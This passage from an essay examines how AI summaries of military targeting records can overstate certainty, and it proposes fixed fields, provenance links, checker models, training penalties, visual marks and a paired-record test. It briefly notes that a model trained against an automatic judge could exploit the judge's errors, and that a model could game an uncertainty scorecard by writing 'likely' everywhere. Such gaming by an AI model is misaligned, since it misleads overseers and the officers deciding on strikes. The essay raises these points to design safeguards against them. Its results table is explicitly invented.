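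One way to close this gap is to make the name and its probability a single field. Whenever the model referred to the building's identity, the program would insert "weapons store (61%) or grain store (29%)" and block the model from typing either name itself. The text would be stiff and repetitive, like the fixed sentence that *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) proposes, which has slots for a result, its probability and its sources, but that seems a minor drawback in a target record.

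Each number also needs a label saying what it measures. Xia and colleagues point out that an uncertainty value can stay the same while people or software start treating it as a measure of something else. An unlabelled 0.61 could be the chance that the building is a weapons store, an image classifier's score, or a language model's confidence in its own summary.

Age needs its own field, because an identification can go out of date, as the one in Minab did. The field should store the date so that software can calculate the current age. Otherwise, a saved summary would still read "seven years old" in 2030.

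If analysts think 0.61 looks more exact than their evidence warrants, they can record a range, such as 0.5 to 0.7. Xia and colleagues note that a range can preserve distinctions that a single figure loses, although the next program may accept only a single figure. Solatorio's method also allows approximate wording. With a tolerance of five percentage points, it would accept "about 60%" for 0.61 and reject "about 80%". "About 60%" is less precise than "61%" but much more informative than the official "likely".

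### Links that expose a shared source

Fixed fields repeat any mistake in the record. If the fusion software counted the informant's two reports as independent evidence, the 0.61 is already too high, as the second premise suggests, and better wording can't correct it.

Provenance links connect each claim to its source document. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that copies quoted passages directly from documents the user supplies, which guarantees that each link points to a real passage in them. But a summary that cites "two reports" could link correctly to both and still mislead the reader if both rely on the same informant. The links also have to trace each report back to its informant.

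An agency could give each original source a code and attach it to every report that relies on that source. The software could then count sources instead of documents. Krishna and colleagues found that similar labels stopped GPT-5.5 from treating two papers on one clinical trial as independent. But tracing old reports back to their origins would take labour, and a reader who sees all the information under one code may be able to identify the informant.

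Links also save readers time but may not help them find mistakes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball summaries against the statistics. Some summaries contained a wrong number close to the right one. When people could hover over a number to see where it came from, they decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident in their decisions, but they were no better at spotting errors. Saving about a minute would help an officer who has six minutes per target, but feeling more confident without catching more errors would not.

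No link can lead to evidence outside the system, such as the 2019 note about the Minab school.

### A second model as a checker

A second model could check the summary against the record before anyone reads it. Software would match each claim to its entry in the record, and the second model would identify which was worded with more certainty. If the summary was, the software would reject it and request another draft. Like fixed fields, this answers the third premise, but it also covers the text around those fields.

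Belem and colleagues suggest a filter of this kind but didn't test one. They did show why the checker has to see both texts. Older software that scored each text separately gave nearly everything a high score, so it couldn't reliably distinguish moderate from high certainty. Their own judge compared the texts directly and did better. However, they validated it only on pairs of texts that make the same claim, and they caution that other uses need separate validation. Comparing a paragraph with a table of probabilities would be one of those uses.

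Redrafting until the checker accepts a summary can fail when the model overstates a claim in most of its drafts. Suppose the checker catches 80% of overstated claims and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones. If the model overstates a claim in 20% of its drafts, only about 5% of the accepted drafts will be overstated. But if it overstates how certain the building's identity is in 90% of its drafts, the checker will accept 18 overstated drafts and 9 faithful ones out of every 100, so two-thirds of the accepted drafts will be overstated. After one or two rejections, it would be safer to show the record's own fields than to keep asking for new drafts.

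The checker may also make the same mistakes as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. An agency should therefore choose a checker from a different developer, but should still expect some overlap.

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

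10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

A different kind of software may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for grading, and found that the language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one of the grading models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

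The question given to the checker also matters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Human judges showed almost no such bias, with their accuracy falling only from 87.3% to 87.0% on answers with weaker wording. If the software asked "Which summary is better?", a checker with this bias could choose "The weapons store" over the version that includes the 61% figure. Newer models may be less biased, but the software should still ask about certainty rather than quality. Ordinary software is enough to confirm that a figure in the summary matches the record.

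### Training for wording that fits the evidence

Developers could also train the summariser to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues suggest showing it rewrites that do so, or penalising it for changes. For n rewrites, where δ is the change in certainty from source to rewrite, a suitable penalty would be

(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / n.

The penalty uses absolute values so that rises and falls don't cancel out. If a model raises one claim by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, the average change is zero but the penalty is 0.3. Without absolute values, training could produce the same result as the researchers' best prompt, which balanced the rises and falls but left about 40% of the rewrites distorted.

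Mark Steyvers, one of the researchers, thinks developers can train these tools to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). That work concerned a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas a summariser has to convey the uncertainty in the record. A summariser could be 99% sure that the record contains the figure 0.61. If the 99% ended up in the summary, training would have made the problem worse.

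Nobody has yet shown that either kind of training works on intelligence records. It would also be expensive, because people agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, so each training example would need several readers. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but a model trained on its scores could learn to exploit its mistakes. Since the Pentagon now uses models from several companies, each company would have to do the training and repeat it for new versions.

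### Making doubt visible on the screen

A reader in a hurry can skim past "61%". A display that draws attention to the figure is meant to address the problem in the fourth premise, that readers treat confident wording as strong evidence.

The most relevant design work appeared in 2025. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues at North Carolina State University and Virginia Tech evaluated eight ways of marking doubtful passages in summaries for intelligence analysts: strikethrough, transparency, television-style static, a coloured fill, background patterns, blurred text, wavy underlines and changes in font weight. Planchart reports in *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries* that the team began with about 150 designs. Analysts preferred simple ones such as strikethrough, which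 suggests rejecting the text, and transparency, which de-emphasises it.

The team also distinguished doubt in the original intelligence from doubt that the model introduces, and designed its marks only for doubt from the model. So "the weapons store" should get a mark, because the record doesn't support it, but the sentence giving the 61% figure should not, because it reports the record correctly. A reader could easily assume the unmarked sentence is safe to rely on, even though the building has a 39% chance of being something else. Doubt in the record needs its own mark, and strikethrough would be a poor choice, because a 61% identification isn't an error to delete.

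This was design research, and the working prototype used scripted text instead of a live model. The team proposed an experiment on what analysts do with doubtful summaries but hadn't run it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also described a planned study of how analysts interpret and use uncertainty information.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) reports an experiment with other readers, who found a model's response easier to check when highlighting showed how factual each phrase was likely to be. They also trusted the response more, which would be an improvement only if the extra trust went to the reliable phrases.

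A visual mark may also be lost when someone pastes the text into a strike proposal or reads it aloud at a briefing. A written "61%" survives both, so marks should supplement the words, not replace them.

If every line had a mark, officers would soon stop noticing the marks, and commanders reportedly bypassed even explicit warnings before the Minab strike. It would help to show the probability and date in the same place on every record and save alarms for doubts that could change the decision at hand. If a strike requires 90% confidence in the identification, 61% should trigger an alarm on the strike request, but not on a request to send a drone for another look.

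This would require officials to choose a number, which US officials have avoided doing in their guidance on "near certainty". They could also require a written reason for overriding an alarm. That would take time, and people could give one without thinking, but investigators would at least know who had seen the doubt. It is the only one of these measures that directly addresses the fifth premise, that no later step restores the doubt.

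### Checking models against analytic standards

Researchers have started to apply the analytic standards in ICD 203 to AI. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted a form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to assess human analysts. The adapted form rates an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the directive's nine standards, one of which covers uncertainty. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) examined whether AI can meet two other standards, separating information from judgement and analysing alternatives. It called for an update to the directive to clarify who owns the analysis.

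The US Air Force has posed the problem as an open research question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, submitted by an office of the 55th Wing, asks how to verify that models meet the standards when they produce intelligence. It lists objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources, but not the expression of uncertainty. The short summary of the building might meet all three, since each of its phrases can be traced to the record.

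Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, which covers a broader version of the question, lists two student papers from 2025. In one, Andrew Keith compared how ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a human research team classified the political aims of past wars. ChatGPT's classifications matched the team's in 60% of cases, and DeepSeek's did in 53%. In the other, Jonathan Nicholson recommends systems that look up current documents before answering, but argues for delaying wide deployment until research resolves problems of cost, data and security. Judging by Air University's descriptions, neither paper tests whether a summary preserves the certainty of its source.

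*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, comes closer to a working system. It argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary chatbot use in more than its stakes, and proposes design principles to suit it. The project tested these principles by building a platform that monitors posts on X and analyses geopolitical events as they happen. The design clearly affected the results, but the platform had trouble with adversarial content and with producing analysis. The trouble with adversarial content matters here because a summary can faithfully preserve the apparent confidence of a post meant to deceive.

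A model could do well on a scorecard question about whether it expresses uncertainty by writing "likely" in every summary, even if the word had no connection to the record. If an agency used another model to do the scoring, it would face the same problem of shared errors as with a certainty checker.

### A test with paired records

An agency could test whether the model writes "likely" regardless of the probability, without finding out what any of the buildings really are. It would take 200 records like the one above and make two copies of each, identical except for the identity probabilities. One copy would give "weapons store" a probability of 0.61 and the other 0.95, with the alternatives reduced in proportion. The model would summarise both copies, and one of them a second time, because its wording can vary by chance even when the record stays the same.

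People who didn't know which copy each summary came from would then pick the summary in each pair that sounded surer. If they picked the 0.95 version only about half the time, the summaries would have lost the difference in certainty. The agency would count these results separately from changes in wording that have nothing to do with certainty.

Next, a group of officers would decide whether to approve a strike, reject it or ask for another look. Each would see only one version of any record. Some would read the full record, some an ordinary summary, and some a summary with fixed fields. These results are invented:

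| What the officers saw | Approved at 0.95 | Approved at 0.61 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full record | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Ordinary summary | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Summary with fixed fields | 79% | 28% | 51 points |

Here the ordinary summaries would have removed most of the effect the probability should have had, while the fixed fields would have kept most of it. If each percentage came from 200 independent decisions, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance.

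If the summaries clearly differed but the decisions didn't, the officers would be overlooking or ignoring the doubt. If even officers with the full record approved both versions equally often, better summaries wouldn't help, and the agency would need stricter rules for approval.

The same method works for the other fields. One set of pairs could change the age of the imagery from seven years to one month, and another could attribute the two reports to two informants instead of one. The test can't show whether the 0.61 was right. Officers may also be more careful in an exercise than in the first hours of a war.

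### The hurried analyst

A model may preserve more of a finding's uncertainty than an analyst who has five minutes and a queue of other targets. It doesn't tire, so if it had fixed fields to fill in, it would treat the last record of a shift like the first. The evidence that people do better than models comes mainly from journalists and medical experts, who were presumably under less pressure. The drone crew in Uruzgan, under heavy pressure, conveyed uncertainty badly.

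The paired test could settle this if some officers read summaries that analysts wrote from the same records, in the time they would have on a normal shift. Belem and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which people rewrite a text one after another, some told to preserve only its meaning and others to preserve its level of certainty as well. Analysts might follow that instruction better than the models did, or they might forget it as they work through the records.

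If the model did better, the agency would have a good reason to let it write the summaries. The analysts could spend the time they saved finding a second informant or ordering new imagery of the building.
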